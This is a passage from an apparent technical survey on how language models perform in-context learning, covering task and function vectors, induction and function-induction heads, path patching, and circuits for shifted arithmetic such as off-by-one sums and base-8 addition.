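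$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Since $A(x)^{\top}A(x) = \lVert A(x)\rVert^2$, the fraction cancels when $\Delta W$ multiplies $A(x)$:

$$(W+\Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(x) + W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big) = W A(C,x).$$

The MLP therefore gives the same output with the demonstrations and the old weights as it would without the demonstrations and with the new weights. For instance, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $A(x)=(1,0)$ and $A(C,x)=(1,2)$. Then

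$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

$\Delta W$ is the smallest change to $W$ that would have this effect. It has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. Dherin and colleagues extended the formula to full transformers, where a bias vector changes along with the weights, and confirmed it numerically in a ten-layer model.

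The model never computes $\Delta W$. To find it, a researcher must run the model with and without the demonstrations and take the difference between the attention outputs. The formula then rewrites that difference as a change in weights. This identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model. In the faulty sums from the first section, it holds whether the model answers 7 or 6. Because the identity takes the difference in attention outputs as given, it does not explain why attention produces a difference that leads to 7.

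The link to gradient descent has a similar limitation. Adding demonstrations token by token gives a sequence of implicit weight changes, and Dherin and colleagues write each change as a gradient step on a loss that varies from step to step. As they point out, any sequence of changes can be written this way. If a step adds a matrix $G$ to the weights, a loss with gradient $-G/h$, where $h$ is the learning rate, will produce it. The description is therefore informative only if the losses are related to the task. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, they are, and the result is again one gradient step on squared error. In a trained regression model with softmax, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. This is suggestive, but that model, too, had been trained only on regression.

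The weight change also depends on the query. Since a rule should be the same for every query, one might hope for a single change that works for all of them. Dherin and colleagues fitted such a change to up to 100 queries in a one-layer regression model, and it worked about as well on new queries as on the fitted ones. We can't tell from the identity whether a pretrained model's response to *foo* and *bar* labels is also equivalent to one fixed change.

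### Training data and the choice of mechanism

Both theories leave open how a model handles a rule that was not in its training data. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on new concepts, but they had been trained on only five. *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (Tang, Peng and Huang, 2025) summarises a result on regression by Raventós and colleagues (2023). Models trained on too few tasks did poorly on new ones, but beyond a certain number of training tasks they could solve new ones nearly as well as the best linear methods. The variety of the training data can therefore determine whether a model generalises to new tasks.

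Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied how variety affects the mechanism. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on patterns of arbitrary tokens. After *cup hat hat pen key*, the right continuation is *key*, because the first three words follow the pattern ABB. After *cup hat cup pen key*, it is *pen*, because the first three words follow ABA. The third word reveals the rule only through its relation to the two words before it.

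In one of their models, three attention heads near the start of the network linked the third token to the earlier token that it repeated. The heads' outputs were similar across all ABA prompts, and likewise across all ABB prompts, whichever tokens the prompts contained. The outputs evidently represented the token's role, A or B, regardless of which token it was.

To measure how much a model relies on such a signal, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. They then took a new ABA prompt and, without changing its words, subtracted the ABA average from the activations at that position in every layer and added the ABB average. If the role signal decides the answer, the model should answer as if the pattern were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which it does.

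With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the intervention's flip rate was 5% for the model with two rules and 95% for the model with ten. Li and Webb took both measurements when the models had just reached 95% accuracy on prompts held out from training, so an accuracy test would have rated them as equally good. The model with two rules must have got its answers in some way that didn't depend on a shared role signal at the third token.

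How it did so is less clear. Li and Webb attribute its success to simple statistics of the tokens. It may instead have represented a repeated *hat* and a repeated *cup* in unrelated ways, and then averaging over many prompts would have removed the information. The low flip rate is evidence against one mechanism but doesn't identify another. The ten rules also had longer patterns, such as ABABA and ABCBA, so the number of rules wasn't the only change.

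Other results from the same experiments strengthen the main conclusion. With two rules, the flip rate rose from 5% at 100 tokens to nearly 100% at 500 or more. When Li and Webb kept training the small-vocabulary models long after they had become accurate, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, which shows that a single model can change its mechanism while its score stays high.

The mechanism did affect accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. Li and Webb trained some models on data in which half of the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, then swapped the two groups at test time. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens had learned to associate each token with its role, so they failed the swapped test despite doing well on ordinary prompts. Models with much larger vocabularies passed the swapped test.

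The architecture mattered much less than the data. Flip rates stayed at or near 100% in two altered transformers and averaged about 90% in a third. They also reached 100% in a network made only of MLPs, though it took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy. That network has no attention, so looking for attention heads would miss its mechanism.

These small models infer the rule in a way that resembles the circuit earlier work had found in Llama-3-70B, but they apply the rule differently. Studying them alone would therefore have suggested the wrong mechanism for how the pretrained model applies it. Llama-3-70B uses two further kinds of attention head to work out which role comes next and to fetch the matching token. In the small models, the two query tokens occupy separate directions in the residual stream at the last position, and the middle layers rotate these directions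 according to the rule until the right token lines up with the output. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, might produce the missing heads, but they haven't tested this.

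## Vectors that carry the task

Li and Webb switched a small model from one pattern to another by swapping an averaged activation. A similar intervention works in pretrained language models. Researchers run a few-shot prompt, save a vector from inside the model, and insert it into a prompt with a query but no demonstrations. If the model then performs the task, the vector must have supplied much of what the demonstrations would have. Two groups reported this in 2023, one calling the vector a *task vector* and the other a *function vector*.

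### Extracting and inserting a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model's lower layers compress the demonstrations into a single vector $\theta$, and that its upper layers apply $\theta$ to the query. To test this on a prompt such as *apple*→*red*, *lime*→*green*, *corn*→, where the answer is *yellow*, they took these steps:

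1. Replace the query with an unrelated one, such as *plum*, and run the prompt through the first $L$ layers.
2. Save the residual stream at the final arrow. This vector is $\theta$.
3. Run the model on *corn*→ alone, and overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with $\theta$ at layer $L$.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and read off the answer.

Because $\theta$ comes from a prompt whose query is plum, it can't simply contain the answer for corn. The second run also has no demonstrations for the upper layers to attend to.

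Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of an ordinary few-shot prompt. The query alone reached only 10% to 20%. Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by trying different layers on separate queries, and a middle layer worked best in every model.

They also inserted the vector for one task into a full few-shot prompt for another. When the demonstrations showed the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts for the first item, the model answered with the first item in 78% of cases. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the *-ing* form, the model gave the *-ing* form in 95% of cases. The vector mostly determined the answer, even though the upper layers could have used the demonstrations.

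### Building a function vector from attention heads

The residual stream at the final token can also contain information that has nothing to do with the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for the attention heads that supply the task information. For each head $a$ and task $t$, they averaged the head's output at the final token over many few-shot prompts, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the labels in each prompt so that inputs and outputs no longer matched, which makes the model less likely to answer correctly. Finally, they put $\bar a^{\,t}$ in place of the head's output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and measured the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

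$$\text{effect}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

If the probability of *sad* as the opposite of *happy* rises from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, the head's effect is 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the largest ones. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept ten of 448. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for the task:

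$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar a^{\,t},$$

where $A$ is the set of selected heads. To use it, they added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the final token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation, changed as follows:

| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector |
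|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the vector recovered a little over half of GPT-J's ability when the prompt contained just the query. It recovered far more when the prompt also contained demonstrations with shuffled labels. Those demonstrations still show the format and the kind of answer to give, and the vector probably lacks some of that information.

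Selecting heads worked better than using the whole residual stream. Adding the averaged residual stream to GPT-J gave only 9.5% accuracy on the query alone. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences that did not resemble the original prompts. After text of the form *The word "x", means*, GPT-J produced an antonym in 1.5% of cases without the antonym vector and in 55.2% with it.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

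The ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the demonstrations' outputs, as induction heads would. But Todd and colleagues found that some of them didn't behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) examined how much the two kinds of head overlap and which kind few-shot accuracy depends on, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

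They gave every head two scores. The induction score measures how closely a head's attention on repeated random tokens matches that of an induction head. The function-vector score is the causal effect that Todd and colleagues defined. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores are still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

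Yin and Steinhardt then ablated heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more, and the difference grew with model size. Ablating induction heads also lowered accuracy somewhat, but mostly because some of them had high function-vector scores too. When the researchers spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with over a billion parameters had about as little effect as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, however, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

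These results seem to contradict the proposal by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most in-context learning because that proposal used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A head can evidently help a model predict long texts without helping it much with few-shot tasks. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models.

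The comparison favours function-vector heads by design, because they are selected for raising the probability of right answers on few-shot prompts, whereas induction heads are selected for how they attend to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, so the result isn't specific to the tasks used to select the heads. It is still unsurprising that few-shot accuracy depends on heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers, and more surprising that the larger models could do without most of their induction heads.

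Induction heads may matter more during training. In the Pythia models they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. If they are right, removing induction heads during training should make function-vector heads form late or not at all.

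### How the demonstrations add up

A function vector averaged over many prompts can't show how the demonstrations in a single prompt combine. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a separate function vector for each prompt, by adding up the outputs of the function-vector heads at the final token. To isolate the contribution of demonstration $i$, they blocked the final token's attention to everything except that demonstration and the query, and computed the vector again. This gave one vector $v_i$ per demonstration. They then looked for weights $w_i$ that would rebuild the full vector:

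$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i.$$

The weights depend only on a demonstration's position, so the same set has to fit every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2 2B, the rebuilt vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation in the real vectors that the weighted sum accounts for, was at least 0.875.

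A fixed set of weights could easily have failed, even though an attention head's output is always a weighted sum of value vectors. The softmax recomputes those weights for every prompt, and hiding the other demonstrations can change how the head divides its attention.

Some of the fit comes from what all demonstrations of a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt each function vector from the demonstrations of a different prompt for the same task, the cosine similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85 and the $R^2$ 0.70 to 0.80. The fit disappeared when they scrambled the directions of the vectors instead. The individual demonstrations therefore contribute something beyond what they share, but less than the figure of 0.875 alone would suggest.

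The rebuilt vectors also recovered most of the real vectors' accuracy when Wang and colleagues inserted them into prompts without demonstrations. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, the $R^2$ fell as low as 0.69, no better than for the mismatched vectors on shorter prompts. The rebuilt vectors still gave between 82% and 112% of the real vectors' accuracy, so what the sum misses may not matter much for the task.

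The weights change when some demonstrations are ambiguous. When the task is to put verbs into the past tense, for example, *let*→*let* is ambiguous and *make*→*made* is not. These are the weights for prompts with five demonstrations, with and without information flow between them:

| Demonstration | Flow blocked | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2, unambiguous | 0.21 | 0.39 |
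| 3, ambiguous | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4, unambiguous | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5, ambiguous | 0.35 | −0.01 |

When the flow is blocked, later demonstrations mostly have more influence. In the normal model, the two unambiguous demonstrations have most of the influence and the last demonstration has almost none.

### Where the heads attend and what they copy

The heads' attention shifts in the same way. Wang and colleagues used prompts with ten past-tense demonstrations, three of them unambiguous. In the normal model, those three received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention to demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues blocked the flow, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% expected if the heads attended equally to all ten.

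In shorter prompts, the heads attended more to unambiguous demonstrations even when the flow was blocked. Giving ambiguous demonstrations the key vectors of unambiguous ones removed this difference. The key vector of *make*→*made* must therefore already differ from that of *let*→*let* in a way that draws more attention, perhaps because the demonstration's output differs from its input.

Information from earlier demonstrations could improve the function vector in two ways. It could direct the heads to better demonstrations, or it could improve what they copy from each one. The first effect works through queries and keys and the second through values, so Wang and colleagues could test them separately. They recorded all three from a normal run and from a run with the flow blocked. They then combined queries and keys from one run with values from the other, and measured how accurately the model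 performed the task with the resulting function vector. The accuracies in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| | Values from blocked run | Values from normal run |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries and keys from blocked run** | $F(0,0)=40\%$ | $F(0,1)=45\%$ |
| **Queries and keys from normal run** | $F(1,0)=70\%$ | $F(1,1)=80\%$ |

Normal queries and keys add 30 points when the values come from the blocked run and 35 when they come from the normal run. The contribution of attention is the average of the two:

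$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big] = 32.5.$$

The same calculation for the values gives $\phi_V = \tfrac12(5+10) = 7.5$. The two contributions always add up to the total gain, which is 40 points here.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on six Gemma and Llama models with up to 27 billion parameters. For ambiguous tasks, they tested 180 combinations of model, task, prompt length and position of the unambiguous demonstrations. Attention contributed at least five points in 146 of these combinations. Values did so in 56, and in all but three of those, attention did too. The effect of values was erratic and sometimes negative. On tasks without ambiguous demonstrations, neither contribution reached five points in 48 of 90 combinations. Information flow between demonstrations therefore helps mainly when some are ambiguous, and mainly by changing where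 the heads attend.

If the model predicts from similar demonstrations, the heads should attend to demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query, as in the gradient-descent construction. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues changed either the query or the demonstrations in a second prompt, then used the final token's query vector from that prompt in the original one. On most ambiguous tasks, changing the query mainly affected how much attention the demonstrations received in total, while changing the demonstrations affected how the heads divided that attention among them. Capitalisation was the exception, with these effects reversed.

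This is good evidence against a simple similarity vote in these heads, but it doesn't show that the final token's query vector represents the rule. In exploratory tests on Gemma-2 2B, demonstrations that just repeated the input or reversed the mapping often produced query vectors that worked about as well as the originals. The heads may need only a rough indication of the kind of task to find the informative demonstrations.

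### Mappings that a single vector can't carry

Task vectors fail on some tasks that the model can perform with demonstrations. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, mixed a mapping with its reverse, as in *a*→*A*, *B*→*b*, *c*→*C*, *D*→. The model has to change the case of each letter, whichever case it starts in. These are some of their results for Llama 7B with ten demonstrations:

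| Task | Few-shot prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper case to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions mixed | 100% | 55% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

With the vector, the model usually produced the right letter on the mixed task, but it got the case right little more often than by guessing. Scores with the vector were also lower on mixed translation and grammar tasks, but that evidence is less clear because few-shot accuracy fell too, for instance to 54% on English and French.

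Dong and colleagues predicted this failure from a conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration blended from all the original ones. In the linear-attention model of the previous section, a single demonstration $u \to z$ gives the weight matrix $W = z u^{\top}$, so the prediction for any input $x$ is $z\,(u \cdot x)$, a multiple of $z$. Suppose $W$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Both must then be multiples of $z$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is either 1, which is copying ($y = x$), or −1, which is negation ($y = -x$). Dong and colleagues identify negation with antonyms, which would explain why the vector works for both copying and antonyms.

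The failure on mixed tasks is better established than this explanation of it. If every prediction were a multiple of $z$, a task vector couldn't turn *a* into *A* and *b* into *B* either, unless *A* and *B* pointed along the same line. Real models do this with 91% accuracy, so their upper layers must do more than the linear model allows. The dummy query could also cause the failure. A vector taken from a prompt that ends in a lower-case letter may specify "to upper case" because that is the correct operation for that letter. Comparing vectors from prompts with lower-case and upper-case dummy queries would test this.

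Counting tasks are also difficult to transfer with a vector. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors for 14 simple tasks from Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of the tasks, the vectors' accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in the prompt, roughly in line with few-shot accuracy. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy on these tasks, although few-shot accuracy had itself improved greatly with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector may not convey.

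A task vector often covers only part of a longer answer. When a task required a different operation on each of several words, the vector usually supported only the first operation. Information about later operations formed at the commas between the answers, but inserting only the activations from the commas didn't fully restore the model's ability to do the task. A model may therefore build a new task vector for each part of a long answer as it writes.

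### Tokens where the vector forms

Li and colleagues used prompts in which *Q:* precedes each input and *A:* precedes each output. They took task vectors from the colon just before the answer, and then from the other formatting tokens. On most tasks, inserting activations from those other tokens at the corresponding place in a new prompt transferred almost none of the task, even though probes could identify the task almost perfectly from the same activations. Information about the task is therefore present through most of the prompt, but it is in a transferable form mainly at the token where the model has to answer.

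*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports a result that looks like a refutation of task vectors. Cheng and Zhang replaced the activation at a single position in Llama-3.2-3B with the average activation from prompts for another task. The model never switched to the other task, no matter which of its 28 layers they used. A probe could identify the task at the same positions with up to 100% accuracy.

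Cheng and Zhang conclude that no single position holds the task. But they tested the last token of the demonstrations, the separator and the first token of the query, and not the final token before the answer, from which Hendel and colleagues took their vectors. Given what Li and colleagues found, a null result at those positions is expected. The demonstrations of the original task remained in the prompt, which might have made it harder to switch the model to another task. But they also remained in Hendel and colleagues' test with conflicting tasks, where the model performed the task of the vector from the final token in at least 77% of cases.

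Cheng and Zhang got the model to switch tasks by replacing the activations at all the demonstrations' output tokens at once. This succeeded on 96% of 50 test inputs for one pair of tasks, but the average over 56 pairs was 16.7%, with most pairs tested on ten inputs. For one pair with a perfect score, they inserted activations from the task "write in capitals" into prompts for doubling numbers. Capitalizing a number leaves it unchanged, so the model apparently only had to repeat its input.

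On three of the best pairs, replacing all of the roughly 19 output tokens worked in 90% of cases, while replacing ten worked in only 10%. Cheng and Zhang infer that every output position contributes necessary information, but the unchanged outputs still support the original task and may outweigh the replaced ones. The success of replacing all the outputs fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the last step of a classification task draws on information stored at the labels.

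### How much of the residual stream the task occupies

Task information seems to take up only a small part of the residual stream. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used prompts about several kinds of factual relation and corrupted the demonstrations so that they no longer showed a consistent one. They then restored only part of the activation from the uncorrupted prompt:

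$$h' = h_{\text{corrupt}} + U U^{\top}\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part of the stream the researchers restored. In Llama-3-8B, restoring 68 to 73 directions out of 4,096 recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. For example, if corruption had lowered accuracy from 90% to 10%, restoring these directions would bring it back to about 73%. Restoring all the other directions recovered nothing. Inserting the part of an activation from a different relation that lies along these directions moved the answers towards that relation, while using equally many random directions had little effect.

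Tang and colleagues don't claim that the whole computation happens in these 70 or so directions. The corrupted prompt still contains the query, and the rest of the model still runs, so the experiment restores only what corruption removed. It narrows down where information about the relation is but doesn't show how the model uses it to find the answer.

### Triggering a computation and explaining it

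Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a task, and two of their observations support this. The vector's effect drops sharply when it is added in the last layers, where a vector that only raised the logits of the right answers should still work. The antonym vector also can't work by a fixed shift in meaning, because if adding $v$ to *happy* gave *sad* and adding $v$ to *sad* gave *happy*, then $2v$ would be zero. Later layers must therefore do something that depends on the word in the query.

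Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a function reference, which lets one part of a program call a function without containing its code. The comparison fits these studies because most of their tasks use knowledge the model already has from pretraining, such as capitals, translations and verb forms. The vector may therefore only need to indicate which familiar operation to perform. High accuracy after inserting a vector is thus compatible with the recognition account from the first section, and doesn't show that the model can build a vector for a rule it has never encountered.

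Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the task vector. Wang and colleagues have since explained part of how the vector forms, at least for simple mappings and for the heads they selected. But their account starts from the vectors $v_i$ and doesn't explain how the model gets from *make*→*made* to a vector for the past tense. How the upper layers use the vector is a separate problem. Ye, Jia and Ren attribute the extra one in the faulty sums to what they call function induction heads.

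## Circuits traced for arithmetic rules

Ye, Jia and Ren looked for a circuit that produces the extra one in the faulty sums. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour. They worked mainly with Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers with 16 attention heads in each. They looked only for what makes the model add the extra one, and took its ability to do ordinary addition as given.

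### Path patching

The search compares two prompts that differ only in the answers shown:

| Prompt | Text | Answer under its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3= | 6 |
| Off by one | 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3= | 7 |

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not whether it affects the answer directly or through other heads, because its output reaches every later layer. Path patching can distinguish the two because the replacement affects only one chosen target, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains.

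*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gives the procedure in detail. To test whether head A influences head B directly, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the off-by-one prompt again with A's output from the standard run, holding all the other heads at their off-by-one outputs. Save the input that B would now receive.
3. Run the off-by-one prompt once more, changing only B's input to the saved one, and see how the final logits change.

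The target can also be the residual stream just before the logits, which shows a head's direct effect on the answer. In step 2 the model recomputes its MLPs, so a "direct" connection between two heads may still pass through several MLPs that the method doesn't identify.

Ye and colleagues measured the effect with the difference between two logits:

$$F = \text{logit}(6) - \text{logit}(7), \qquad r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{off}}}{F_{\text{off}} - F_{\text{std}}}.$$

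$F$ was 7.17 after standard demonstrations and −1.26 after off-by-one ones. A patch that fully restored ordinary addition would have an $r$ of −100%. They kept heads whose effect exceeded 2% in either direction, or about 0.17 in the logit difference. That left 18 of the model's 672 heads, which they sorted into three groups.

### Three groups of heads

In the demonstration 1+1=3, the model predicts 2 at the equals sign, following ordinary addition. Eight previous-token heads in layers 29 to 38 then attend from the 3 back to the equals sign, where the residual stream contains that prediction. The model can then detect, at the position of the 3, that the answer shown differs from the expected one.

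Ordinary addition gives 6 at the last equals sign. Six function induction heads, in layers 25 to 39, attend from that position to the answers in the demonstrations and retrieve something like "add one". An ordinary induction head copies an earlier token, whereas a function induction head would detect how earlier answers differed from the expected ones and pass on that difference.

The third group consists of four consolidation heads in the last two layers. They attend only to the current position and the start-of-text marker, and seem to weigh 6 against 7.

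This account is a hypothesis that Ye and colleagues inferred from attention patterns and patching, and the evidence is strongest for the middle group. When they replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from the standard run, off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the share of ordinary sums rose to 100%. Setting the outputs to zero, or to an average over standard sums, had the same effect. The model went back to answering 6 instead of producing arbitrary numbers, so the ordinary addition must happen without these heads.

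The layers where the logits change also fit this account. Logits computed from the residual stream at each layer diverge between the standard and off-by-one runs after layer 25. The logit difference between 6 and 7 drops sharply after layer 38, and two of the strongest heads are in layer 39.

Ye and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of what the consolidation heads do and why they exist. When inserted into other prompts, three of the four heads suppressed every answer except the ordinary one, while the fourth did the opposite. Together, they promoted the ordinary answer, opposing the effect of the function induction heads. The corresponding heads in Mistral 7B had weaker effects.

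### Partial effects that add up to "+1"

To see what each function induction head contributes, Ye and colleagues added its output from the off-by-one prompts to a simple copying prompt, such as 2=2, 3=. They recorded which digits became more or less likely relative to the number $x$ that the model would normally copy. They also tested three weaker heads that had missed the 2% threshold.

None of the nine heads carried a clean "+1". One suppressed $x$ and promoted the digits on either side of it, another promoted digits greater than $x$, and another suppressed digits smaller than $x$. These invented changes to the logits show how such rough effects can add up when $x$ is 6:

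| Effect of the head | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses $x$, promotes its neighbours | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Promotes digits greater than $x$ | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Suppresses digits smaller than $x$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −2 | +2 | +1 |

Only the total identifies 7 as the answer. A researcher who studied just the first head might conclude that it moves the answer one step in either direction.

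Ye and colleagues found the same kind of division in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2, the combined effect was closer to "+2" than to "+1". That model got only 6% of single-digit off-by-one sums right, so the mechanism helps explain a failure as well as successes.

These results also rule out copying as the whole explanation. The accuracy tests excluded sums whose answer had appeared in the demonstrations. In the insertion test, the digits that a head promoted depended on $x$, whereas a head that copied a 7 would have promoted 7 every time. Copying still helps, since Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B were more accurate when an earlier demonstration contained the answer.

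Most of the heads also had an effect on standard addition, where together they promoted $x$ and suppressed $x-1$. Ye and colleagues suggest that the heads may normally sharpen or double-check the answer, and that the model uses them differently when the demonstrations are faulty. When the demonstrations were off by two or by a negative number, some heads changed their effect to match, while others still suppressed $x$. A head in layer 25 contributed most when the offset was 2 or −2.

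### Reuse in letters and multiple choice

If the heads carry a general instruction to shift the answer, they should also matter in other tasks that involve a shift. Ye and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice exam questions whose demonstrations gave the letter after the correct one, such as C instead of B. They also used a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places down the alphabet, as in *c*→*e* and *x*→*z*.

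Ablating the six heads found using sums greatly reduced accuracy on both tasks, and the model's answers moved back towards the unshifted ones. The model still got 12% of the shifted exam questions and 36% of the cipher letters right. Also ablating the three weaker heads reduced accuracy to almost zero on the exam questions and to zero on the cipher, so those three may specialise in letters.

This is good evidence that one set of heads serves several tasks, but each task moves the answer along a familiar ordered list, so the heads may represent something closer to "next in order" than to an arithmetic operation. They may also depend on which shifts appeared in pretraining. On the cipher, Gemma-2 9B did reasonably well only with shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. A shift of 13 probably works when 12 doesn't because it is a long-standing convention for hiding text on the internet.

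### Base-8 addition and its shortcut

Base 8 has no digits above 7, but decimal addition followed by a correction gives the right results, as in the program described earlier. For sums with two-digit answers, the correction depends only on the units digits:

| Units digits add up to | Example | Decimal result | Base-8 result | Model treated the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 93% |
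| 8 or 9 | 13+35 | 48 | 50 | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 14% |

In the second and third rows, the correction amounts to adding 2 to the decimal result. Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-2 9B on 100 prompts of each kind, with 32 demonstrations per prompt.

When the units digits added up to 8 or 9, the model left the decimal result unchanged in 68% of cases and corrected only the first digit in another 16%, which would turn 48 into 58. The needed adjustment was thus missing or incomplete 84% of the time. When the digits added up to 10 or more, it was missing 83% of the time. An answer such as 48 contains an 8, which can't occur anywhere in 32 correct base-8 demonstrations, so the model missed a very simple regularity.

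Overall accuracy would hide most of this. If all units digits from 0 to 7 were equally likely, 36 of the 64 pairs would need no correction, so plain decimal addition would score about 56%. At the rates in the table, the model would score about 59%. Someone who saw only that score could easily conclude that the model partly understood base 8, when it was mostly adding in decimal.

The few corrections seem to come from the function induction heads, because with the six heads ablated, the model gave the uncorrected decimal result on all 300 prompts. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can induce "+2" to some extent but struggles when "+2" applies only under a condition. Learning the full rule would also require inducing the condition, which these heads apparently don't supply.

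A small experiment in the same study gives an even clearer example of a misleading score. Ye and colleagues trained three-layer transformers from scratch on a mixture of prompts with standard sums and prompts with sums two too high. The models scored 75.7% on prompts with sums one too high, which were not in the training data, but only 16.0% on standard sums and 10.6% on sums two too high. They had apparently learned to average the two training rules regardless of the demonstrations, rather than to generalise to a new rule.

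Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found independent evidence in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, that decimal addition can come before conversion. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month. When they moved part of an activation from this prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. When they moved the corresponding part from 6+8= into a question about months, it tended to answer February. The model evidently added 6 and 8 in decimal before converting the sum to a month.

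When the model named the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the right sum could still be recovered from the activation in 63% of tests. So the conversion failed more often than the addition, as in base 8. The calendar questions are evidence that the model adds first and then converts, but they don't show how a model could induce the conversion from demonstrations, because they state the task in words and the model knows the months from pretraining.

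### "Add k" in a few directions

The faulty sums need a familiar step and a new one. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler rule that adds the same number $k$ to every input, as in 5→8, 1→4, 2→5 for $k=3$. The inputs had the same range for every $k$ from 1 to 30, so the prompts for different rules differ only in the information they give about $k$. With five demonstrations, Llama-3-8B-instruct reached 87% accuracy.

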